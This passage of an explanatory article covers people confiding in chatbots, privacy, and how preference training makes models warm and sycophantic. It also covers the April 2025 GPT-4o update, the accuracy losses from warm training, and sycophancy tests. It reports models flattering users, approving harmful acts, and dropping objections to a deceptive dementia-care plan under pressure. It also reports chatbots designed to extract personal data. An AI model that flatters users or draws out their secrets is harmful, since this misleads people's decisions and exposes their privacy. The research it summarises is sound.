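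|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | One recorded message with two labels | Fear 3.00 against 3.45 (*d* = 0.44) | AI label: less negative feeling (0.28), anxiety (0.57) and stress (0.37) |
| 2 | 1,099 | One recorded message with three labels | Fear 2.80 against 3.17 (*d* = 0.34) | AI label: less negative feeling (0.23), anxiety (0.30) and stress (0.27) |
| 3 | 448 | A real chatbot and real people | Fear 1.39 against 1.74 (*d* = 0.43) | None found |
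| 4 | 499 | One chatbot with two labels | Empathy against expectations 71.92 against 65.49 (*d* = 0.28) | None reported |
| 5 | 294 | One chatbot with two labels | Empathy against expectations 59.27 against 50.13 (*d* = 0.35) | AI label: support rated more effective (0.33) |
| 6 | 401 | A real chatbot and real people | Indirect effect through empathy only | None found |

Fear runs from 1 to 5. Empathy against expectations runs from 0 to 100, where 50 means "as empathetic as I expected".

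### The same message from a coworker or an AI

In Study 1, participants imagined working in a university bookstore and arriving half an hour late because of roadworks. They heard a recording of their supervisor speaking rudely to them, then wrote about it either to a coworker they usually talked to about work or to an AI system. After a short wait, everyone heard the same recorded message of support.

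Because the message was identical, the moderate differences in the ratings must come from the label. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one with the AI label would report less fear about 62 times in 100. The AI-label group's average of 3.00 is also the middle of the scale, so many people who thought an AI had read their account still worried somewhat about how it judged them.

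A coworker may gossip or bring the matter up again, so Study 2 added a third group, who believed the message came from a stranger at a support hotline. Fear averaged 2.80 with the AI, 3.12 with the stranger and 3.21 with the coworker. The difference between the stranger and the coworker was small enough to be chance, so familiarity with the coworker does not explain why fear was lower with the AI.

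Both studies took place in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the "AI system" was a scripted recording labelled as AI. The studies therefore measured the effect of people's ideas about AI at a time when most of them had not yet talked to a language model. The recorded voice was male in every group, which may have affected how much people feared its judgement.

### Real people and real chatbots

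In the summer of 2023, participants in Study 3 described their last bad encounter with another person, such as a rude stranger in a restaurant or a disrespectful neighbour. About half sent the description to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rest sent it to a person the researchers had recruited to offer support. Each side could send one message.

People again feared the AI's judgement less, but both averages were near the bottom of the scale. Someone who complains about a third person's rudeness to an AI or an anonymous stranger probably has little reason to fear judgement. In the bookstore story, by contrast, participants had arrived late and might expect some blame.

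The two groups did not differ overall in negative feeling, anxiety or stress. Raveendhran and Foulk had predicted only an indirect effect, and they found one with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. People who wrote to the AI were less afraid of judgement, and people who were less afraid were less distressed.

An indirect effect can exist without an overall difference if something else cancels it out. The researchers point out that the replies varied in quality, and some people may have written something that helped enough to make up for the extra fear. Distress could also have caused the fear rather than resulted from it, because participants rated both at the same time and upset people may worry more about what others think. In either case, people would on average have felt about the same afterwards whether they chose this chatbot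 or a willing stranger.

Participants did not express more distress to the chatbot either. Raveendhran and Foulk counted words for negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness, and found no significant difference between messages to the AI and messages to a human in any of Studies 3 to 6. This is weak evidence against greater disclosure, since people can reveal a secret without using emotion words, as in "I never told my wife about the money."

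### Empathy from an unexpected source

In Studies 4 and 5, all participants talked with the same GPT-4o chatbot. The researchers told half of them that it was a chatbot and the other half that it was a trained person at a support hotline. After discussing a bad encounter, participants rated whether the listener had been less or more empathetic than they expected.

In Study 4, the chatbot exceeded people's expectations whether it was labelled as AI or as human, and by more when it was labelled as AI. People may have expected less empathy from an AI, so this does not mean that they found it more empathetic than the supposed human. In other research that Raveendhran and Foulk cite, people felt less heard once they learned that a reply came from AI.

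The researchers did not check whether participants believed what they heard about the listener. Anyone who suspected that the hotline worker was really a chatbot might have rated the worker lower as a result, which would exaggerate the advantage of the AI label.

In Study 5, participants also rated the support as more effective when they thought it came from AI. The researchers measured two other beliefs that could explain this. Participants thought the AI was more likely to help them with future problems (*d* = 0.52), and they felt freer to express negative emotions to it (*d* = 0.39).

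When the researchers analyzed all three explanations together, receiving more empathy than expected still had an indirect effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.15. The interval for help with future problems was 0.21 to 0.56. The wish for future help may therefore matter more than surprise at the AI's empathy. Study 5 was the only one of the six studies in which the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

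Study 6 again compared the chatbot with real people, but in back-and-forth conversations. Participants rated the two kinds of support as about equally effective. The interval for the indirect effect through exceeded expectations, 0.002 to 0.31, only just excluded zero. The chatbot therefore had no overall advantage in either study that compared actual people with an actual chatbot. The advantages in the table come from studies in which only the label differed.

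All the participants were employed adults in the United States who were paid to take part online. Customs about judgement and asking for support differ between cultures, so the results may not hold elsewhere. The participants described minor upsets and rated their feelings straight after the reply, so the results cannot show whether the relief lasts until the next morning, whether people would feel it when describing a bereavement, or whether it makes anyone more likely to seek help.

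Raveendhran and Foulk expect the effects to change as people gain experience. Someone who receives warm replies from a chatbot every day will stop being surprised by them. They also warn that making AI support very humanlike may bring back the worry about judgement. Companion apps, whose chatbots have names, faces and personalities, seem a good place to test this, but their users often say they feel safe.

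### Shame, burden and gossip

Interviews show why people might choose to confide in a chatbot in everyday life. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) describes early interviews in which shame was perhaps the most intimate theme. Many participants told chatbots things they did not feel comfortable telling other people, sometimes including a therapist. They often described the chatbot less as someone to talk to than as a place where they felt "no shame". To someone who thinks of it that way, a chatbot is like a diary, with no listener to form an opinion.

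For *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. One participant, who is on the autism spectrum, said people would judge them for oversharing and that telling certain things to AI felt safer. Another filtered what they said to a therapist but not what they said to the chatbot. A third had worries that returned at two in the morning and seemed too repetitive to take to friends.

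The last of these reasons has little to do with judgement. A friend can be exhausted by a phone call at that hour without thinking any less of the caller. One of Vecchione's interviewees did not want to "burden" loved ones, and one of Eom and Renner's used the same word about the people around them. A chatbot could relieve someone of guilt about taking up a friend's time even if they did not fear the friend's opinion at all. Scales of fear of negative evaluation measure worry about a listener noticing one's faults, so they would miss this relief.

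Other users value the chatbot's lack of connection to anyone they know. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, most of whom mainly used Replika. One found it easier to confide in Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". The same user saw no risk that Replika would tell anybody, whereas friends are not always discreet.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar descriptions of a safe space from 18 users, but also cites research that associates frequent self-disclosure to chatbots with lower well-being. Interviews like these can establish that some people feel less ashamed or less of a burden, and how they explain it, but not how common the feeling is.

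Eom and Renner recruited only through Reddit forums about AI companions and chatbots. They note that their sample probably favours English speakers who are comfortable with technology and willing to discuss such relationships in public. They also required repeated or sustained use, which excludes anyone who confided in a chatbot once, felt foolish and stopped. Chiu and Foote's participants were between 18 and 44 years old. Neither study could include teenagers under 18, and people deeply ashamed of using a companion app are unlikely to volunteer for an hour's interview about it.

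### The company that keeps the conversation

Even if a chatbot forms no opinion of its users, the company that runs it can usually read and analyse what they type. Chiu and Foote distinguish horizontal privacy, which concerns what other people in a conversation learn and might repeat, from vertical privacy, which concerns what a company or government collects. When two friends use a messaging service, the risk that one of them might gossip is separate from the risk that the company might store the messages. On a companion app, the listener is the company's own product, so anything a user confides to the character also goes to the company.

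Most of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed knew this. One said they worried more about the company than the technology. Another trusted the company to use the information wisely, and a third thought their data was probably not very important. Several doubted that deleting a conversation would remove the company's copy. Vecchione found similarly mixed attitudes, and people who knew more were not necessarily more concerned. Some understood the systems well and were relaxed about the risk, while others cared but felt they could do nothing about it.

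Many of Chiu and Foote's participants took precautions, using false names or separate email addresses or withholding photographs. One thought it was fine to share any text because nobody could trace it back to them, while a company could trace a face. But a message that mentions a rare illness and a job at the only school in a small town could identify its writer without a name or photograph.

How people felt about a chatbot also affected how careful they were with it. One participant was more guarded with ChatGPT because it seemed like an intelligent box, whereas the companion seemed more like a person with an identity. That impression is not evidence of which company keeps less data or protects it better. Several participants worried more about a company losing their conversations, and with them the companion's memory, than about it collecting too much.

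Raveendhran and Foulk cite earlier research in which people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked by algorithms than by humans. They attribute this, like the comfort of AI support, to the absence of a listener who seems to care about the result. An employee might resent a manager who stands behind their chair but hardly notice software that records every keystroke, even though the manager may read the record later. SimSensei's interviewees made a similar mistake when they thought they were alone with a computer while an operator was listening. They felt no less safe than those who really were alone with it.

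### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) tested what could happen if someone set out to extract secrets from conversations, which a company that stores them may have no plan to do. The researchers randomly assigned 502 people to talk with either an ordinary chatbot or one designed to draw out personal details. Participants learned the study's full purpose afterwards and could withdraw their data.

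More than 90% of people who talked with chatbots designed to extract personal information disclosed some. When the researchers instead used an ordinary form, which asked people to volunteer details in return for a more personal conversation, only 24% did. More than 80% of chatbot users responded to every request for information, compared with 6% of those who saw the form. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports that the chatbots could lead people to reveal up to 12.5 times more than they otherwise would.

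The comparison with the form probably overstates the effect of conversation, because the form was optional and came before the chat that people had signed up for. Participants were also experienced paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. They mostly disclosed fairly ordinary details, such as their age, hobbies and country, though some also mentioned health conditions or income.

Zhan and colleagues compared several approaches. Chatbots that asked for details openly and those that first gave the user something useful collected the most details. But users rated these two kinds as riskier for privacy, thought they asked for too much, and more often admitted to giving them false answers. When the researchers checked some of the admissions against the recruitment site's records, they confirmed 40 cases of false information, 33 of which involved these two kinds of chatbot.

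A third kind responded with sympathy and reassurance. It collected less information than the other two, but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot. People trusted it about as much as the ordinary one and gave it false information about as rarely. Of the three approaches, sympathy was the least likely to make users suspicious, and many of the interviewees wanted it from a chatbot.

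## How training makes replies warm and agreeable

ELIZA's mild manner came from the lines Weizenbaum wrote for it. A current chatbot's replies aren't scripted, but they typically open with sympathy or praise, call the user's worry understandable, and include an apology if the user has objected to something. Much of this manner comes from preference training, in which people choose between replies and their choices shape what the model produces. People like both kindness and agreement, so these choices can also make a model more likely to agree with users who are wrong.

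### From raters' choices to a reward

After its initial training, a language model can only continue a text. Given "My boss ignored my idea again", it might produce sympathy, an insult or a second complaint in the same voice, because people have written all of these after similar sentences. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company narrows this range. OpenAI first trains the model on good replies written by people or existing models. The model then writes new replies, several reward signals score them, and further training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

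Human comparisons are a common source of such a signal. A rater reads a message and two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. Raters cannot read every reply the model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict their choices. It assigns each reply a number r, the reward, and developers fit these numbers to the raters' choices with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

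P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers A. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 95% if A's is higher by 3. The same formula can rank chess players from a list of who beat whom.

Developers then train the chatbot towards higher reward. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because training for reward alone can produce odd text that the reward model overrates. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard version of the method, the ideal probability of each reply is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β weakens the penalty and allows a larger change.

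### A worked example

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that she spent the family's holiday savings on a motorbike without telling her husband, and asks whether he is overreacting. Reply A takes her side. Reply B is just as polite but explains why he might be angry. Suppose raters choose A 60% of the time.

The odds in favour of A are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the formula gives a reward gap r(A) − r(B) of ln 1.5, about 0.405. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.405/0.1), which equals 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 57.7. The trained model then takes her side 57.7 times out of 58.7, or about 98% of the time, and gives the reply that four in ten raters preferred only about 2% of the time.

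| β | Odds of the agreeable reply | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 to 1 | 98% |

The example assumes that only two replies are possible, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that training reaches the ideal result. In practice, a model can produce a vast number of replies, many of which combine sympathy with criticism, and developers often stop training early. A starting model that leaned the other way, taking her side only 10% of the time, would take it about 87% of the time after the same training. Raters told to check facts may prefer the agreeable reply less often, or not at all. The value of β means little by itself because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

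Other reward signals can weaken the effect further or reverse it. Suppose a second signal, for sound advice, scores reply B 0.5 higher than reply A. B's total is then about 0.095 higher, and the trained model takes the woman's side only 28% of the time. If the developer halves the weight of the second signal, A's total is about 0.155 higher and the model takes her side 83% of the time. A modest change in the weights can therefore make a model that usually disagrees with her usually agree.

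### How people rate a chatbot's empathy

People respond well to the kind of writing that this training produces. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) tested separately the effects of who wrote a message and who the recipient thought wrote it. Messages from AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports, in a summary of that experiment, that the two effects roughly cancelled out. When both kinds of message were labelled accurately, recipients felt equally heard. That comparison is the closest to ordinary use, since most people who open ChatGPT know they are writing to an AI.

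Later tests have also found that the label matters. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes a test in which AI wrote every reply and the researchers randomly labelled each one as human or AI. Readers found the "human" replies more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that AI had edited them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 people rated medical advice that seemed to come from a human, from AI, or from a human working with AI. They rated the "human" advice as more empathic than the "AI" advice (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28). They rated the "human with AI" advice no higher than the "AI" advice. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so it seems to have changed their opinion of the adviser rather than their reading of the text.

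Raveendhran and Foulk found an advantage for the AI label, but this does not contradict these results. Their participants rated empathy relative to what they expected, and they expected less empathy from AI.

People can also rate a machine's empathy highly without wanting to hear from it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that participants more often chose a human, even though they gave the AI higher ratings. Most earlier experiments could not have detected this because they assigned participants to a human or an AI.

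People do not always prefer the warmer reply. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot, most of which included some companionable behaviour, such as talk of the chatbot's feelings. They then showed the conversations to 628 Americans and to 3,646 people in four countries. These observers liked the companionable chatbots less than the plain ones and trusted them less as a source of information, but the differences were tiny, at most 0.13 on the rating scales. Claims of a relationship with the user, such as calling the user "my darling", put people off most consistently, but replies that dismissed the user's feelings also put them off.

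The observers were reading someone else's conversation, and endearments that embarrass a reader may please the person receiving them. The plain chatbots were also already fairly warm. An automated check found that the user was validated in 57% of the conversations in which the researchers had not asked for it. The study is therefore better evidence about adding intimacy to a polite chatbot than about politeness itself. Preference training with raters like these could well produce a chatbot that is sympathetic and affirming but doesn't use endearments.

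### Approval for people in the wrong

Researchers use the word sycophancy for replies that agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Early studies looked for agreement with false statements. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines approval of the user's actions, which is harder to check because a quarrel between friends has no established correct answer. A chatbot can approve of the user's actions while contradicting what the user says, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

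Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. One set of messages came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which readers had decided the writer was in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the replies that took a clear position approved.

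The human approval rate for the forum posts is 0% because the researchers selected posts that readers had condemned, so an individual reader might well have been more lenient. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful acts, so its explicit approvals amount to roughly a tenth of the whole set. The headline result, that AI approved "49% more often than humans", is probably a difference in percentage points, because a ratio to a rate of zero cannot be calculated.

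The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be approving or critical. All participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

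| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | In the right: approving against critical | Willing to repair: approving against critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict | 801 | Human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. This may be partly because the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

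None of the experiments included a group that received no advice, so the differences could come from approval making people more certain, criticism making them less certain, or both. Cheng and colleagues had considered using neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The effects were also smallest in the most realistic experiment. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly because people's beliefs about these can still change. Someone who has been feuding with a brother for ten years may be harder to influence in either direction.

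Participants rated the approving chatbot's replies about 9% higher in the conversations about real conflicts, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many described approving models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If raters also favor approving replies, a reward model will learn to score approval highly, as in the worked example.

People rated advice as lower in quality and less trustworthy when they thought it came from AI, but the advice changed their view of the conflict just as much. Whether approval came in a warm, friendly tone or in neutral, machine-like language also made no detectable difference to their judgement of the conflict.

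### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company meant to make the model's personality more intuitive, but found that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday, April 27, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

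ChatGPT displays thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies, and the update used those clicks as an additional reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same thing happens in the worked example when the developer halves the weight on sound advice. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed. A click also records how a user feels about a reply at that moment, so the woman with the motorbike might click thumbs-up on Friday and regret following the advice by Sunday.

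Before the release, the model scored well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, which it later described as the wrong call. The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem, because people like sycophantic replies.

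OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block launches over personality problems, and let some users try new models early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to let users choose among several personalities. The posts give no evidence about the results of these plans. But that August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to users' complaints about the withdrawal of GPT-4o.

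### Warmth without preference training

Raters' preferences may not be the only cause. People often soften the truth to spare each other's feelings, so warm language may often accompany agreement in the human writing that models learn from. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model in a warm style, without raters, would be enough to make it less accurate.

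In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. They instructed it to make each reply sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to leave every fact unchanged. They then trained five models, from a small version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

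In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the warm models made more mistakes on all four kinds of question. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. One warm model was asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat. It expressed delight at the question and replied that many such foods can "sneak in hidden meat ingredients". The project's web page includes another example, about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

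The gap widened when users expressed sadness along with their question, with the warm models' error rate 11.9 points higher than the originals'. When users stated a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points. Happiness and anger did not significantly change the gap, and it narrowed to 5.24 points when users deferred to the model.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' higher error rates. Four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and all five refused harmful requests at rates similar to their originals, so the training had not caused general damage. Warm replies were shorter, but length explained little of the difference in errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a curt, neutral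 style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect in the same direction as warm training.

The cold models are the best evidence that the warm style caused the errors, rather than further training as such. But the instructions for the warm style also asked for "acknowledging and validating" users' feelings. A model trained to validate feelings may also validate beliefs, while one trained only to be informal and friendly might not. The experiment cannot separate the effects of validation and friendliness, and the researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The five models also date from 2024, and commercial developers may use more elaborate training.

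### Tests on newer models

Researchers now test several kinds of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the early work, which found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Later tests apply pressure over several turns or check whether a model protects the user's self-image too much. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a test in which a user disputes a correct answer four times with increasing force, from a simple objection to a citation. The model fails if it abandons the correct answer.

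Recent models do very well on simple tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 720 replies from four models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to probes such as questions with a false premise. Under two ways of prompting, 22 of the 24 failure rates were 0%, and the highest was 6.7%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the test has become too easy. One of the four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, also scored all the replies, including its own, and may have missed subtle cases.

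Harder tests still find large failures. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested four models on a dementia care question that involved a plan to deceive patients. Five versions of the question put increasing social pressure on the model to support the plan. A good reply met seven criteria, such as mentioning the risks of deception and suggesting honest alternatives.

| Model | Score with least pressure | Score with most pressure |
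|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Under the most pressure, Mistral Large helped carry out the plan and raised almost none of its initial concerns. Its score fell overall but rose from 3.0 on the third version to 5.4 on the fourth, so the exact wording seems to matter as well as the amount of pressure. These scores come from one question in one field, so they don't measure how often a nurse or a relative would get such a reply. But they show that a model that has raised objections to a plan can omit them when the user seems committed to it.

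### Whether developers can train warmth and accuracy separately

Developers could reply that none of this is inevitable. A good doctor can kindly tell a patient that a lump needs a biopsy, and a model could learn to do the same if it were trained with separate reward signals for warmth and accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can be both warm and accurate. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, tone and approval varied independently, which shows that a reply can be warm and critical at once. The warm models in the Oxford study did about as well as before on most standard tests, so their errors elsewhere do not seem to come from lost knowledge. That study trained models on warmth alone, so it shows what happens when a developer neglects accuracy, as the maker of a small companion app might, but not what happens when a developer rewards both. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest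 rewarding both, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They say it is still unknown whether either method would preserve both qualities.

Training for accuracy separately from rater approval should be easiest for questions with known answers. A developer can automatically check replies about the capital of France, for example, and give accuracy more weight than the raters' preferences. We would expect the near-zero results on simple tests if developers had done something like this, but the results do not prove it.

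Personal advice is harder because there is usually no correct answer to check a reply against, so the developer has to rely on people's judgement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred approval whether its tone was warm or neutral, so removing the endearments would not remove that preference. Raters who read a conflict as outsiders might do better than users, since the forum's readers readily found the writers at fault. Cheng and colleagues recommend training for long-term social outcomes instead of immediate satisfaction. To do that for the woman with the motorbike, a developer would need to know how the marriage was going months later, preferably from both her and her husband.

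## How people decide that a chatbot is harmless

A man who has asked a chatbot for a hundred recipes and always received polite answers may conclude that it couldn't hurt anyone. He cannot inspect the model, so he relies on its manner, his past conversations, what friends and newspapers say about chatbots, and what he believes such a program can do.

Someone who has talked with a chatbot only about food can be misled by its politeness, by those conversations, by newspaper stories, or by his idea of what a chatbot can do. The politeness comes largely from training. The conversations give him little evidence of how the chatbot would answer someone who wants to stop taking their medication. Newspapers favour unusual cases, and his idea of what a chatbot can do may date from a time when his could only write text.

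### Harm to oneself, to others and to society

A retired teacher who uses ChatGPT for crossword clues might think it is harmless to her, worry about what a companion app is doing to her grandson, and expect AI to put many of her former colleagues out of work. These views are consistent because they concern different risks. Her evidence for each also differs, since she knows her own use firsthand, her grandson's mostly from what he tells her, and the effect on jobs only from forecasts.

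People can think something is harmless because they believe it means well, as with a large but gentle dog, or because they believe it is unable to do damage, as with a wasp in a jar. Psychologists who study how people form impressions of each other measure two similar qualities, which they call warmth (friendly intentions) and competence (the ability to act on intentions).

### What Americans compare AI to

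In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues measured the warmth and competence of the metaphors people use for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans, about 1,000 a month, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They lost four months of data to technical problems. Each participant completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words. The researchers excluded some answers, including 276 that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors.

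People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain (10% each), a search engine (9%) or an assistant (8%). About 2% compared it to a friend, and 57 people (0.5%) compared it to a thief.

To score the metaphors, the researchers used a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They also made embeddings of words that people associate with warmth or coldness, and subtracted the average for the cold words from the average for the warm ones. The result is a direction that runs from cold to warm, and a metaphor's score depends on how closely its own embedding e(m) points the same way:

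warmth(m) = cos(e(m), average e(warm words) − average e(cold words))

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers calculated competence in the same way from a different set of words.

Over the period, the average perceived warmth of AI rose by 41% while its perceived competence fell by 8%. People became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer or a search engine. Nobody asked the participants whether AI was dangerous, but seeming friendlier and slightly less able could make it seem more harmless. Nearly all the common metaphors still scored above zero for competence, though, and the fall may be a correction of early hype, as more people tried chatbots and noticed their mistakes.

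The percentages can make small changes sound large. On a scale from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07 is a 40% increase. The method also scores the associations of words rather than the speaker's opinion. "Shoddy thief" and a remark that AI predicts the next word and has no understanding both received positive scores for warmth, while "Like an imaginary friend" received a negative one. Such errors may average out over thousands of answers. But different people answered each month, so the trend does not show that any individual came to see AI as warmer.

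### Use and trust

The participants also rated how much they trusted AI. The best predictor was how much they used it, followed closely by the warmth and competence their metaphors implied. Age, gender and ethnicity were weaker predictors. All the measures together explained only 21% of the variation in trust.

Cheng and colleagues measured what they call "frequency" of use by asking which of eight named AI products, or any others, a person had heard of or used. Someone who had tried five chatbots once each could therefore appear to be a heavier user than someone who talked to ChatGPT every evening. They also measured use and trust at the same time, and they say they cannot tell from their data whether people come to trust AI by using it or try more products because they already trust it.

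Trust is also a broader idea than harmlessness. Manoli and colleagues asked heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika about two kinds of trust. Affective trust makes people willing to admit their worst mistakes, and cognitive trust leads them to take advice about work. Replika users reported much more affective trust than ChatGPT users (5.74 against 4.03), but almost the same cognitive trust (4.56 against 4.49). People who felt close to a companion were therefore more willing to confide in it, but they did not rate its advice any higher.

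That closeness did not clearly extend to AI in general. Replika users expressed less caution about AI and more trust in it than ChatGPT users did, but the difference in how much the two groups thought AI threatened people could have been due to chance.

### Why Replika users and non-users disagree

In *Chatbots as Social Companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) asked 82 regular users of Replika, recruited mainly through a Reddit forum, to rate how their relationship with it had affected their social lives. They also showed a description of the app to 135 people in the United States and Britain who did not use it, and asked them to imagine having such a relationship. Both groups answered on a scale from 1 (very harmful or very bad) to 7 (very helpful or very good), with 4 as neutral.

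| Question | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on social interactions | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| Effect on relationships with family and friends | 4.84 | 3.80 |
| Effect on self-esteem | 5.57 | 4.15 |
| Depending on the chatbot a lot | 3.91 | 2.29 |
| The chatbot developing into a living being | 5.69 | 2.78 |

On average, non-users rated the three effects close to neutral, and neutral was their most common answer to each, although the paper's abstract says they saw these relationships as harmful. They objected far more strongly to the idea of depending on a chatbot or of it coming alive. Of their written comments, 30.5% were entirely negative and 25% were entirely positive, while 82% of users wrote only positive comments.

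The simplest explanation is that users know the effects from experience and non-users are guessing. Self-selection could produce the same result, because people who had bad experiences with Replika probably stopped using it and left the forum. Suppose 100 people try a companion app, which helps 40, makes no difference to 40 and harms 20. If everyone it harmed leaves, along with half of those it didn't affect, a survey of the remaining 60 will find that it helped two thirds and harmed nobody.

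People may also judge a chatbot harmless to justify their decision to use it. They tend to think well of things they have spent time and money on, partly because otherwise they would have to admit a mistake. One user in the survey had bought a lifetime subscription after about three weeks, and would have found it awkward to call the relationship harmful. Non-users may justify themselves too, by finding fault with something they have decided not to try. One said chatbot relationships were for people "who cannot make real friends".

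People who had used Replika for longer rated its effects slightly better. This could be because the benefits grow with time, because disappointed users leave early, or because people become more committed to defending their choice. The answers on dependence are slight evidence against the last explanation, since users were neutral on average about depending on the app, and those who only wanted to defend it would have had reason to defend that too. Guingrich and Graziano acknowledge that their users selected themselves and that a single survey can only show correlations. A better test would randomly assign people to use the app and keep surveying those who gave it up.

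Users also credited Replika with more capacity to feel than non-users did (3.60 against 1.96), but not with more capacity to plan and act (3.61 against 3.91, a difference that could be chance). A chatbot that seems more able to feel, but no more able to plan, is not especially frightening. Guingrich and Graziano found that users who thought Replika more human-like also thought it did them more good, and non-users who thought so expected more good from it. They had considered that a more human-like chatbot might instead disturb people.

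### Descriptions given before a conversation

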